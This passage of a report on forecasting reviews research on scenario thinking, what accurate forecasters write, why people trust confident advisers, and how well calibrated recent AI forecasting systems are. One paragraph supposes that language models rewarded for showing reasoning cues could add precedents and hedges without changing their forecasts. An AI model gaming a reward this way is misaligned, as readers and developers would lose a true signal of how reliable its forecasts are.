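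Each outcome gained probability as the experts pictured it, which raised the total. Caution alone would have moved probability from one outcome to another without changing the total. In Tetlock's example, Quebec secedes, then the Atlantic provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. An expert following that plot finds it hard to keep the alternatives in mind. Making such forecasts consistent again would require dividing them all by 1.58, so a stated 40% would become about 25%.

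LeCompte adds that more detailed scenarios made the totals worse, and that imagining change had a greater effect than imagining things staying the same. Foxes working in their own field, who had otherwise forecast best, were affected most. Hedgehogs dismissed many of the scenarios as far-fetched. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise.

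Caplan concludes that open-mindedness made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte, however, calls the evidence of lower accuracy limited, which seems right because the exercise covered only two countries.

The Good Judgment Project later had more success with scenarios. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that some participants learned to identify the forces behind an outcome, explore their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. This improved their accuracy about as much as the project's training in probability did. The scenario course may have done better than the earlier exercise with Tetlock's experts because it also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a rule those experts had broken. Researchers have since tried story-form prompts on AI models, and it would be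 easy to automate a check that the models' probabilities add up to 100%.

### What accurate forecasters write

These experiments show how stories affect the probabilities people give, but not whether accurate forecasters write differently from inaccurate ones. Testing that requires many rationales from people whose accuracy is known. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can give a probability for a political event and explain it. They took 441 yes-or-no questions and removed forecasts whose explanations were very short, not in English or mostly quoted, as well as people with fewer than five explained forecasts. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people.

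Users of the site choose their own questions, so someone could get a good average Brier score by answering only easy ones. Zong and colleagues therefore compared each score with others on the same question by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread. Suppose the average on an easy question is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and on a hard one 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.05 on the easy question and 0.20 on the hard one has done equally well on both, one standard deviation better than average.

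They then compared the explanations of the 500 best forecasters with those of the 500 worst:

| Feature | The best 500, compared with the worst 500 |
|---|---|
| Average length | 69 words and punctuation marks, against 47 |
| Explanations with at least 100 of these | 18.5%, against 8.3% |
| Hedging | More uncertain statements and more tentative words |
| Emotion | Weaker, whether positive or negative |
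| Time | Less about the present and future, more about the past |
| Readability | Harder to read |
| Sources | More explanations with quotations |
| Kinds of word | More numbers and nouns, fewer verbs and pronouns |

Most of these differences, including the smaller attention to the present and future, remained significant after a strict correction for running many tests at once. The greater attention to the past did not. The phrases that best identified the two groups fit the pattern. "It seems unlikely", "based on the" and "however" pointed to a good forecaster, and "it will be", "will continue to" and "he's a" to a bad one. Cato Unbound describes a similar contrast among Tetlock's experts, with hedgehogs preferring "moreover" and foxes "however".

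The better forecasters wrote longer sentences and used harder words. Their sentences may have been harder because they contained more evidence and more qualifications, but the result doesn't support the idea that a smooth explanation is a sign of a good forecast.

Zong and colleagues also trained computer models to sort forecasters into the better or worse group using only their text. The models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used little more than counts of words and word pairs did about as well as neural networks. This test left out everyone in the middle. When the models had to classify the best and worst 1,000, nearly everyone, their accuracy fell to at most 65%. Some errors were unavoidable because most people had explained only about ten forecasts, so some were in the wrong group by luck.

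In a harder test, the models received only the first explanation each person had written. Of the 100 people a model ranked highest, between 64 and 67 belonged to the better half. Ranking the same people by the Brier score of their first forecast put 62 people from the better half in the top 100. One explanation was therefore about as informative as one result, and a reader can use it before the outcome is known. But either one alone is very poor evidence of skill.

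### Which signs hold up?

In a second study, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, looked for particular habits of reasoning as well as kinds of word. They were especially interested in *comparison classes*, the groups of similar past events from which a forecaster can take a base rate. One of their examples is a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017. The first comment makes the better story, but only the second helps to estimate how often such launches happen.

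Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written rationales, and used existing software to measure two kinds of complexity. *Dialectical* complexity means weighing conflicting views, as in "however", while *elaborative* complexity means adding more reasons on the same side, as in "moreover". They examined 27,507 rationales by 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, and 69,263 rationales from the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with accuracy.

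| Feature of the rationales | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 |

Comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy in both groups better than length alone did, but the correlations were modest. The highest in the table was .32, for comparison classes. At that level, if you picked two forecasters at random, the one who used more comparison classes would be more accurate about 60% of the time. Part of that correlation also reflects how the project was organised. Superforecasters had training, worked in teams and wrote 60 to 83 words on average, while untrained people working alone wrote 24 to 36, so the software may partly have been detecting which group a writer belonged to.

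Tentative words were a much less dependable sign of a good forecaster. Zong and colleagues had found that good forecasters used more of them, and the same was true in the 2019 tournament, but the relationship almost disappeared in the Good Judgment Project. Training even reduced tentative wording while it improved accuracy. Someone who learns to write "this has happened in three of the last 20 years" may no longer need to write "perhaps", because a number can express the uncertainty more exactly. A forecaster who doesn't hedge therefore isn't necessarily less humble.

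Forecasters' written rationales were a better guide to their accuracy than their own reports of good habits. In the last year of the project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only .15, while the program's scores for the same people's rationales correlated at .33.

### Confident compared with whom?

Zong and colleagues used the political data to compare different people. To find out which of one person's forecasts were more likely to be right, they used financial data. They collected 16,044 notes by 19 stock analysts who forecast companies' earnings per share between 2014 and 2018. They measured each error as a proportion of the actual earnings, then compared it with the same analyst's usual error to remove differences in skill between analysts.

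In these notes, the relationship between hedging and accuracy was reversed. The 4,000 most accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate. Zong and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true because skilled forecasters express more uncertainty in general, but any one forecaster is more likely to be right when they sound more certain.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts on the same questions, without giving probabilities. Ana rarely uses assured wording, while Ben uses it most of the time.

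| | Assured wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 68 of 80 right (85%) |
| Ben | 52 of 80 right (65%) | 11 of 20 right (55%) |
| Both together | 71 of 100 right (71%) | 79 of 100 right (79%) |

Ana and Ben are each right 10 percentage points more often when they sound sure. But across both forecasters, assured forecasts are right 8 points less often than hedged ones, because most of the assured ones are Ben's. An editor who has worked with Ana for years can learn something from her sounding sure. But a stranger who reads one forecast from each and believes the more assured one will usually choose Ben, whose assured forecasts are right less often than Ana's hedged ones.

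The real evidence for this pattern is less clear. Zong and colleagues' two findings come from different subjects, so the reversal could be due to a difference between politics and finance. They also checked whether analysts who hedged more were more accurate on average, and found a correlation of −0.24 between hedging and error. This is in the expected direction, but with only 19 analysts, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about a third of the time.

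The companies themselves may also explain part of the result. An error measured as a proportion of earnings becomes enormous when earnings are close to zero. One analyst forecast earnings of $1.63 a share for the chemical company Olin, which then lost one cent a share, so the error was 164 times the size of the actual figure. Analysts probably hedge more when they write about companies in trouble, and those are the companies where such errors occur. Their hedging would still be useful to a reader, because it would show that they knew which companies were hard to predict. But it would reflect the difficulty of the subject more than how sure the analysts felt of being right.

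The example suggests comparing an AI forecasting system's wording only with its own wording on other questions, since two systems may differ in tone because their developers trained them to write differently. Even within one system, the comparison needs testing because language models use hedges inconsistently.

### Would the signs survive a reward?

All these signs come from people who had little reason to fake them, because both tournaments and the website scored the probabilities. The precedents and counterarguments in their rationales were therefore largely a by-product of the work behind the forecasts. If organisers began to reward precedents and counterarguments, forecasters could supply them without doing that work.

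In its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. It judged some trained forecasters on how well their rationales followed its guidelines, the first of which was to find a comparison class and calculate a base rate. It judged others on both the guidelines and accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues' figures let us compare both groups with trained forecasters under the project's ordinary rules. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average, so higher is better.

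| Trained forecasters | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, ordinary rules | 46 | 0.01 |
| Alone, judged on guidelines | 62 | 0.00 |
| Alone, judged on both | 58 | 0.09 |
| In teams, ordinary rules | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams, judged on guidelines | 73 | 0.18 |
| In teams, judged on both | 68 | 0.22 |

People whom the project judged on the guidelines alone wrote about a third more and were no more accurate. Across all years and conditions, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that judging people on the guidelines added 21 words to a rationale and 0.04 to accuracy, while training added 16 words and 0.09. Judging people on the guidelines also increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training or teamwork did, though both of those improved accuracy more.

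This was a mild test because the guidelines described sound habits that the forecasters had learned as a way to become more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues warn that their results come from tournaments devoted entirely to accuracy, and they call for tests in settings where people also write to persuade.

Language models' forecasts would be much harder to judge by their rationales, because the models can easily produce the signs of careful reasoning. A model can add a precedent, a "however" and a "perhaps" to any rationale without changing the probability it gives. If developers rewarded models for including these signs, the rationales for good and bad forecasts would probably look alike, and a program trained on human rationales, like that of Zong and colleagues, would be much less useful.

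Signs of a good forecast should stay useful for longer if a reader can check them. For example, a reader can look up when North Korea last launched a medium-range missile and judge whether the stated probability fits how often such launches happen, but can't verify a "perhaps". A motivated writer can still choose the comparison class that suits the conclusion. The base rate would differ depending on whether the writer counted all North Korean missile tests, only the longer-range ones, or only those during negotiations with the United States.

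## Why do people believe confident forecasters, and when do they stop?

A stranger's confident wording is weak evidence that their forecast is right, but people who need advice often have little else to go on. Psychologists explain how people use an adviser's confidence in two main ways. According to the *confidence heuristic*, listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge and believe whoever seems surest. According to the *calibration hypothesis*, listeners reward confidence only if it proves warranted, so an adviser who was sure and wrong loses more credibility than one who was unsure and wrong.

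Both explanations predict that people will believe the more confident adviser when they don't know the advisers' records. The predictions differ once people can find out how often each adviser was right, so the most informative experiments let them find this out.

### Taking confidence for knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely a series of stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always favoured the same side as the first but was about 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80% where the first said 65%. The students also saw whether each stock rose. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers were on the right side for 18 of the 24 stocks.

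In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds said they would hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's news release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought they had seen.

The students may have been scoring the advisers badly, though, and not simply trusting confidence. If the moderate adviser said 75% every time and the overconfident one said 90%, and each had 18 hits and six misses, their Brier scores would be 0.19 and 0.21, so the moderate adviser would be better. But the overconfident adviser would be closer to the truth on the 18 stocks they both got right. A student who asked "who was closer?" after each stock would choose the overconfident adviser three times out of four, and would overlook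 how much further off that adviser was on the other six. Price and Stone suggested that students may have liked the extreme forecasts because they distinguished more clearly between stocks.

### When a confident witness is wrong

The calibration hypothesis comes from research on witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that errors hurt witnesses' credibility more when the witnesses had been confident about them. The British Psychological Society describes a scenario with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident one more credible.

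This is a sensible reaction. When a witness who was sure turns out to be wrong, the mistake shows that their certainty is unreliable, which casts doubt on everything else they were sure about. A mistake by an unsure witness doesn't raise the same doubt, because they had already warned the listener that they might be wrong.

In a second pair of experiments, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) asked people to choose between opposing witnesses to an accident. The choices depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, rather than on either one alone. The researchers concluded that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence against it.

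That evidence was much easier to use than the evidence in the stock experiments, because recognizing a single exposed mistake requires no arithmetic. To catch the overconfident stock adviser, a student had to notice that six misses in 24 were too many for someone who kept saying 90%. A calibrated adviser would do that badly only about 3% of the time, but few people would work this out while reading.

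### Free, hidden and paid-for records

Sah and colleagues tested both explanations with a task that let them vary confidence and accuracy separately. They showed people head-and-shoulders photographs of strangers and asked them to estimate each stranger's weight by spreading probability over 14 ten-pound ranges. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. After making an estimate, participants saw which range an adviser favoured and how confident the adviser was, and could then revise their answer. The researchers told participants the adviser had seen a full-length picture.

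The fictional advisers averaged either 95% or 30% confidence. They were either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, by two to four weight ranges. In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the person's true weight after each of these photographs. They then saw five more photographs, without confidence levels or feedback, before rating their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

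| Adviser's record | Averaged 95% confidence | Averaged 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence improved the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But it had no significant effect on how far people followed the advice. They moved their estimates 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's answer and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

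In the second experiment, 377 people each saw five photographs. Some got free feedback on whether the adviser had been right, and some got none. Others could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far people moved towards the adviser's answer.

| Feedback on the adviser | Averaged 95% confidence | Averaged 30% confidence |
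|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The nine-point gap with free feedback could easily be due to chance, and the first experiment showed a four-point gap in the other direction. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect. People's ratings were more cautious than their behaviour. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 when they couldn't check the record and 4.41 when they could, but they followed the advice to about the same extent in both cases. So a survey that asks readers how much they trust a forecaster may underestimate the forecaster's influence on them.

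When feedback was for sale, people were less willing to buy it if their adviser was confident. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Out of five opportunities, those with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times on average, and those with an unsure one 1.58 times. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often people bought it. People therefore gave less scrutiny to the advisers whose records they most needed to see, those who were most certain and always wrong.

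Among people who never bought feedback, those with a confident adviser moved 83% of the way toward the advice, while those with an unsure adviser moved 42%. Among people who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect. But people chose whether to buy it, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

It can be reasonable not to check. A ticket was a lot to give up for information that could help only with the remaining photographs, and someone who presumes that an adviser is well calibrated has little to gain from checking a claim of 95%. But an overconfident adviser benefits from this presumption and also discourages the check that would disprove it.

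The free feedback was also unusually clear. A well-calibrated adviser who said 95% every time would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts. Real forecasters are more like the stock advisers, whose records look respectable until someone counts their misses.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* examines how well people correct for subtler differences in confidence. Its participants relied too much on advisers who were generally overconfident, although an adviser's average confidence did not predict accuracy. They paid too little attention to whether an adviser was more confident than usual, which did predict accuracy. By the paper's estimates, they made only about two fifths of the ideal correction for how confident each adviser usually was. In the invented example of Ana and Ben, readers like these would know that Ben tends to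 sound sure but would still believe him too often.

### Do advisers exaggerate on purpose?

If confidence attracts customers, advisers have a reason to exaggerate it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which people tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell. Advisers were overconfident when they had a customer to themselves, and competition made them more so, even when some advisers were better than others.

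Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes what appears to be the same research, in which customers had to guess people's weights. Before buying advice, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's answer. More confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This increase in precision disappeared when customers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

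The customers' behaviour is hard to reconcile with that of the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who got free feedback and mostly judged their adviser by accuracy. This may be because the customers were choosing among several advisers before seeing any advice, so stated confidence was the easiest thing to compare. Each participant in the study had only one adviser.

Overconfident sellers may sincerely believe their own claims, but some overconfidence seems to be an attempt to gain influence. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) showed 120 advisers grids of black and white squares. The proportion of black squares gave the probability that a coin was in a black urn, so the study could compare the advisers' claims with the evidence. The advisers claimed more confidence than the squares justified, and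 exaggerated more when the client had been ignoring them than when the client had chosen them. Misreading the squares could explain general overconfidence, but not why it grew when an adviser was losing influence.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, cite research by Van Zant (2022) and others as evidence that advisers sometimes knowingly overstate their confidence, partly to make a good impression. This may not explain all overconfidence, because experts also give intervals that are too narrow when they aren't selling advice, as finance chiefs did when forecasting the stock market.

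How much a listener should trust an adviser's confidence depends partly on the adviser's motive. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be justified when they share the listener's goals, as on a hiring committee, but that it leaves listeners vulnerable to people who project confidence to sell something.

### When an interval makes advice more persuasive

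Gaertig and Simmons's own experiments, which are much larger, suggest that advisers should not hide their uncertainty, though the findings above might suggest otherwise. In 12 studies, they asked 17,615 people to predict quantities such as the total points in an American football game, then showed them a forecast. The forecast came from a statistical model in ten studies and from a human adviser in two. Some people saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others saw the same guess with an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on their own prediction or the adviser's.

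In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the other study, they followed it slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance. The effect was usually small. In the largest football study, with 3,842 people, the interval raised the share of choices that favoured the model from 30% to 33%.

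Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval makes an adviser look more credible because people know that a football score is uncertain. In a study about other people's preferences, participants rated the same guess as slightly more accurate when it came with an interval. But an interval also lets people check their own prediction. If the model gives only "45", someone who guessed 75 points learns only that the model's forecast is lower. If it also gives an interval of 30 to 60, they learn that 75 is unlikely. The table separates people whose own prediction fell inside the adviser's interval from those whose prediction fell outside it. It shows how far people moved towards the advice for COVID-19 deaths, and how often they chose the advice for the other subjects.

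| What people predicted | Own guess inside: no interval → interval | Own guess outside: no interval → interval |
|---|---|---|
| Football points, largest study | 24% → 27% | 56% → 61% |
| Baseball hits, human adviser | 26% → 28% | 46% → 59% |
| COVID-19 deaths in the United States | 43% → 37% | 49% → 56% |
| Other people's preferences, 95% interval | 32% → 28% | 36% → 46% |

The interval had more effect on people whose guesses fell outside it. Among people whose guesses fell inside it, the effect was smaller and sometimes reversed, perhaps because they took the interval as confirmation that their guess was reasonable. Gaertig and Simmons did not plan this comparison, but the pattern held in most of the studies where they could check for it. This suggests that much of the interval's effect comes from the information it gives, and only part from people liking modest advisers.

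An interval can also make bad advice more persuasive. In the baseball study with a human adviser, the adviser's best guesses were random numbers, and participants would have done better to keep their own predictions. But adding an interval increased the share who followed the advice from 31% to 35%. Readers who have learned to distrust confident wording may still trust a forecast too much because it looks statistical.

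### People who distrust certainty

Some people treat high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and considered a moderately confident adviser more expert. The pattern appeared with financial advice, product performance and sports results.

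When the situation itself suggested that the outcome was highly certain, the reflective participants stopped rating confident advisers lower, so they weren't rewarding modesty for its own sake. They seem to have considered how sure anyone could be about the subject, much as Kahneman and Klein advise.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied. Advisers could even seem more expert after lowering their average confidence, provided they varied it more. This reaction makes sense, because discrimination requires giving different probabilities to different events. But an adviser who varied the probabilities at random would make the same impression until the outcomes were known.

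### Comparing like with like

Much of the reason these studies seem to conflict is that the researchers changed different things. Price and Stone made a probability more extreme, as if one forecaster gave a 65% chance of an interest-rate cut and another 80%. Sah and colleagues attached either high or low confidence to the same guess. In both cases, the more confident adviser claimed to know more. If that claim were true, the advice would be worth more, so it is reasonable for someone who can't check the claim to give the advice more weight.

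Gaertig and Simmons added a statement of confidence to a guess that had none, as in changing "Inflation will be 3%" to "Inflation will be 3%, with a 75% chance of between 2% and 4%." Someone who prefers the second version could also prefer a forecaster who says 80% to one who says 65%. Gaertig and Simmons also compared 75% intervals with wider 95% ones, and people followed both equally often. But both intervals described the same uncertainty, and the 95% one was wider only because it had to include the answer more often. A direct test of whether people follow overconfident forecasts more often would give them two intervals labeled 95%, one of them half as wide as it should be.

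Gaertig and Simmons's results are good evidence that a forecaster can publish a reasonable interval without losing influence, at least with Americans online who are forecasting sports, deaths or opinions. But they tested only numerical intervals, and they point out that people often use verbal probabilities differently from numbers. "A cut is likely" gives no interval, and readers may disagree about what probability it implies. The results don't show that readers welcome vague wording such as "perhaps" and "it remains to be seen", or how people respond when a language model supplies a fluent explanation along with its number.

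Price and Stone's students saw the outcomes and still preferred the overconfident adviser, while Sah and colleagues' participants marked confident advisers down for being wrong. Sah and colleagues suggest the results differed because the students had no money at stake and the gap between the two stock advisers was too small to make the overconfidence obvious. The stock forecasts also had only two possible outcomes, which favours extreme forecasts when people judge them one at a time. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

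Publishing a good record may also not always help a forecaster. Sah and colleagues' accurate advisers gained credibility when people could see that they were right, but these advisers were never wrong. Gaertig and Simmons showed some people a baseball model's past predictions beside the actual results. In one study, this made people about five percentage points less likely to follow the model, even though its predictions were better than their own. Seeing how far it missed on individual games may have put them off. In an earlier study, the same kind of record made people nine points more likely to follow the advice, but those participants had no other information about how many hits a game usually has.

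The studies also disagree about who resists confidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a greater "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, liked the overconfident adviser more. Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people, meaning those who catch their own mistakes on a test, liked such advisers less. Both results could be right because these are different traits, but neither experiment settles the matter.

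The stock pickers, weight guessers and statistical models in these experiments gave no reasons for their forecasts. Pulford and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, expect confidence to matter most when people can't easily put their reasons into arguments. Someone who can demonstrate that an answer is right may convince others without sounding sure. A written rationale could therefore weaken the effect of confidence by giving readers something to check. But nobody can demonstrate that a forecast is right before the event, so a rationale could also give readers another reason to believe a confident forecaster.

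## Are AI forecasting systems overconfident?

Some AI forecasting systems are overconfident and others are too cautious. The same model can be either, depending on the kind of question, the prompt and the pages its search returns.

### Calibration on recent events

In the newest test, the average of four models' forecasts was about as well calibrated as prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but its discrimination was only about half as good. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected 150 questions from these markets in September 2026. They saved what four search services returned while the questions were open, and later gave the saved results to the models. The comparison covers the 144 questions that had resolved.

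The models mostly lacked information. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while market traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. The traders probably had sales or streaming data that the search services didn't cover, and a model can't make up for missing data by raising or lowering its confidence.

The models' forecasts were as widely spread as the market's. If they were half as good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, either the models' forecasts were a little too extreme or the market's were not quite extreme enough. It is difficult to say which, because calibration is hard to measure on only 144 questions.

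The average also obscures one badly overconfident model. Events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming match. Its accuracy improved significantly when Tao and colleagues gave it search results from another service, so some of its error came from the evidence it received.

A larger test shows how much systems differ. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,400 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The systems searched a stored collection of web pages, so they couldn't find later news. The table converts the scores into the units used above for Tetlock's experts. The first row is a specialised system that Liptay and colleagues built, and the others are commercial models with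 a search tool and a simple prompt.

| System | Calibration gap | Variation captured | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised system | 4 points | 41% | 0.119 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 points | 37% | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 points | 34% | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 points | 29% | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 points | 19% | 0.165 |

Tetlock's experts had gaps of 14 to 16 points, but they were mostly forecasting years ahead, so the two tables aren't fairly comparable. Grok was the best calibrated of the commercial models but also the least accurate, so someone who chose among them only by avoiding overconfidence would have chosen the worst one. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who gives London's base rate for rain every day and never looks at a radar.

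The calibration curves of the other three commercial models fell below the line of perfect calibration, meaning that events happened less often than the models forecast. Forecasting too high isn't quite the same as being overconfident. A 70% forecast is overconfident if such events happen 60% of the time, but a 30% forecast is underconfident if such events happen 20% of the time. If a system makes both errors, moving all its forecasts away from 50% would correct the second and worsen the first.

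The evidence from football is also mixed. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities of a win, draw or loss, but it averaged results from seven model versions, so opposite errors could have cancelled out. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models over 104 matches. The models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration, presumably because they gave different probabilities to the same favourites.

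*LLM-SoccerArena* also asked the models for their overall confidence in each forecast, and ranked the answers separately for each model and prompt. The favoured result came true 73% of the time in the most confident group and 50% of the time in the least confident group. As with the invented forecasters Ana and Ben, comparing a model's confidence across its own forecasts can be informative, even if comparing it with another model's confidence is not very useful.

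### When a model judges its own answers

The clearest recent example of overconfidence comes from models predicting whether they themselves will be right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a leading model for the probability that it would settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model gave every conjecture at least a 50% chance, and 62% on average, but settled only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

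The probabilities still helped identify which problems were worth trying. The model solved three of the eight problems it gave a probability of 80% to 89%, but only two of the 42 it gave less than 60%. Nine successes are too few to measure precisely how well the probabilities separated the problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but they clearly show that the model was overconfident. Moore and Healy found that people also tend to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks.

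Forecasts can also be overconfident when the model has to name an answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that its developer had trained for forecasting. It received news articles and an open-ended question, then gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. When it gave a probability of about 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, they were right 44% of the time. Below 50%, its probabilities were nearly calibrated.

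One possible reason is that the model chooses the answer it rates most likely. If it overrates an answer, it is more likely both to choose that answer and to be overconfident in it. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, someone else chooses the event to be forecast. Training may also contribute. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can worsen calibration. Sarfati and colleagues explain that rewarding only correct answers treats a confident wrong answer the same as a cautious one.

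### How far do older findings apply?

The common belief that language models are overconfident forecasters comes partly from models that are now obsolete. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that models of the GPT-3 generation often did worse than a constant forecast of 50% because they tended to give very high or very low probabilities. Lu tested 12 later models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024. Most were reasonably calibrated when they gave very low probabilities, but their high probabilities were too high. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to some events, only half of which happened, while GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for probabilities up to about 70%. Tao and colleagues and Liptay and colleagues tested none of these 12 models, so Lu's calibration curves are poor evidence about the newer systems in their tests.

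Tests on past events can also make a system look better calibrated than it is. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages, one service's results practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. With those results, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the market achieved on live evidence. A model that has been given the answer can forecast 98% and be right, which hides any tendency to be that confident without good reason. Lu collected the news for 334 questions after the event, but the models scored about as well on the other 130, for which Lu had collected it beforehand.

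### Forecasts too close to 50%

AI forecasting systems can also be too cautious. Alur and colleagues found in 2025 that the models in their system pulled forecasts towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They attribute this to training the models on people's ratings of their answers.

Their two examples are less convincing than their statistics. In one, OpenAI's o3 model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index rose, but the model had found that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a sensible forecast. In the other, o3 lowered the chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive from 98% to 97%, to allow for unknown events. The month in question included the Paris Olympics, so the reduction wasn't obviously too cautious.

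Better evidence comes from what happens when developers *extremise* the forecasts, moving them away from 50%. Alur and colleagues convert the probability to odds, raise the odds to a power of about 1.73 (the square root of 3), and convert back. For a forecast of 60%:

Odds = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

New odds = 1.5^1.73 = 2.02

New probability = 2.02 / (1 + 2.02) = 67%

The same formula turns 40% into 33% and leaves 50% unchanged. Raising a forecast from 60% to 67% reduces the squared error from 0.16 to 0.11 if the event happens, and increases it from 0.36 to 0.45 if it doesn't. The change therefore reduces the average squared error only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

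On one set of ForecastBench questions, the formula improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so its forecasts had been underconfident on average. Alur and colleagues took the power from earlier theoretical work instead of choosing the one that best suited their questions. Developers can also *recalibrate* by fitting the correction to past forecasts and outcomes. When Alur and colleagues fitted theirs on a different benchmark, the score on the ForecastBench questions improved only to 0.1104, so a correction fitted to one set of questions may help much less on another.

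Their results also cast doubt on the idea that training alone caused the caution. When they applied the formula to superforecasters' combined forecasts on the same questions, the power that worked best was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. Training may help to explain why the system's forecasts needed a larger correction, but the superforecasters, who had never been through such training, needed one too. As with the Good Judgment Project's crowd, the caution may be partly because each run reads different pages and so has only some of the available information.

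More recent systems have gained less from such corrections. In 2026, Murphy tried recalibration on two models and found small gains with Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Murphy also tested a formula that averages the runs on the log-odds scale and can move the result towards 50% when the runs disagree, which is the reverse of extremising. On the test questions, the formula worked best when it did not move the result at all.

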